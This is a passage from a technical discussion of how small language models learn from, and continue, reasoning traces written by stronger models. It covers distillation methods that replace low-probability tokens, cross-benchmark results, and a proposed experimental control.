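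Better use of a partial trace explains only part of the gains. Each model wrote its own trace during the test, and training made the traces shorter, so the first 128 tokens may contain more of the solution than before. The model also had up to 200 tokens for its answer after the cut, enough to do some further work. To isolate the change in how the model uses a prefix, an experimenter would have to give it the same stored prefixes before and after training and allow only a short answer.

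Some of the skill carried over to other problems. The copy trained on GSM8K gained 13.4 points on MATH-500 at 512 tokens, but its accuracy on Countdown stayed within about 2 points of the original at every limit. A low forced-answer curve can therefore reflect a lack of practice on one kind of problem and missing necessary working on another, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

### A few improbable tokens

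Strong traces can also be bad training material for a small model. *Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models*, a summary page that reproduces a paper's abstract, attributes this to a small number of tokens to which the student assigns very low probability. In the abstract's method, Interleaved-Policy Distillation, the teacher proposes each token of a trace. If the student gives that token a low probability, the student substitutes its own, and the teacher continues from there. Training on these traces raised Qwen3-0.6B's average score on seven benchmarks from 24.55 to 29.72. Removing unsuitable traces, or ignoring the improbable tokens during training, did not help as much as changing the traces as they were written.

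Reverse Speculative Decoding is a similar method that adapts the stronger model's traces to the small model being trained (the student). Training Qwen3-0.6B directly on a stronger model's traces lowered its average accuracy by 20.5%, whereas training it on the adapted traces raised it by 4.9%. The best predictor of failure was the share of tokens to which the student gave a probability below 1%. Traces adapted to Qwen3-0.6B did not work for four other small models, so whether a trace is suitable depends on the student.

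Two other studies had similar findings. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that models learned more from their own traces than from those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The paper's explanation is that a model training on another model's traces has to learn a new style and a new ability at once. In *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026), traces generated from a controlled mixture of teacher and student worked better than traces from either model alone.

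These results concern learning to write a trace, which is harder than continuing from one. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, imitating very improbable traces reduced the variety of the model's solutions and hurt later training, but the same traces worked well as starting points. If a student fails to learn from a strong trace, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would fail to use the trace as a prefix.

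Interleaving could still help create the most informative missing control, a version of the provider's prefix in the receiver's own style. The receiver would replace the provider's tokens to which it assigns the lowest probability, and an experimenter would compare its accuracy after the original and interleaved prefixes. An improbable token may carry the idea the receiver lacks, so the experimenter would need to confirm that the replacements preserved every mathematical step. Otherwise, a lower score could come from a missing step instead of the change in style.
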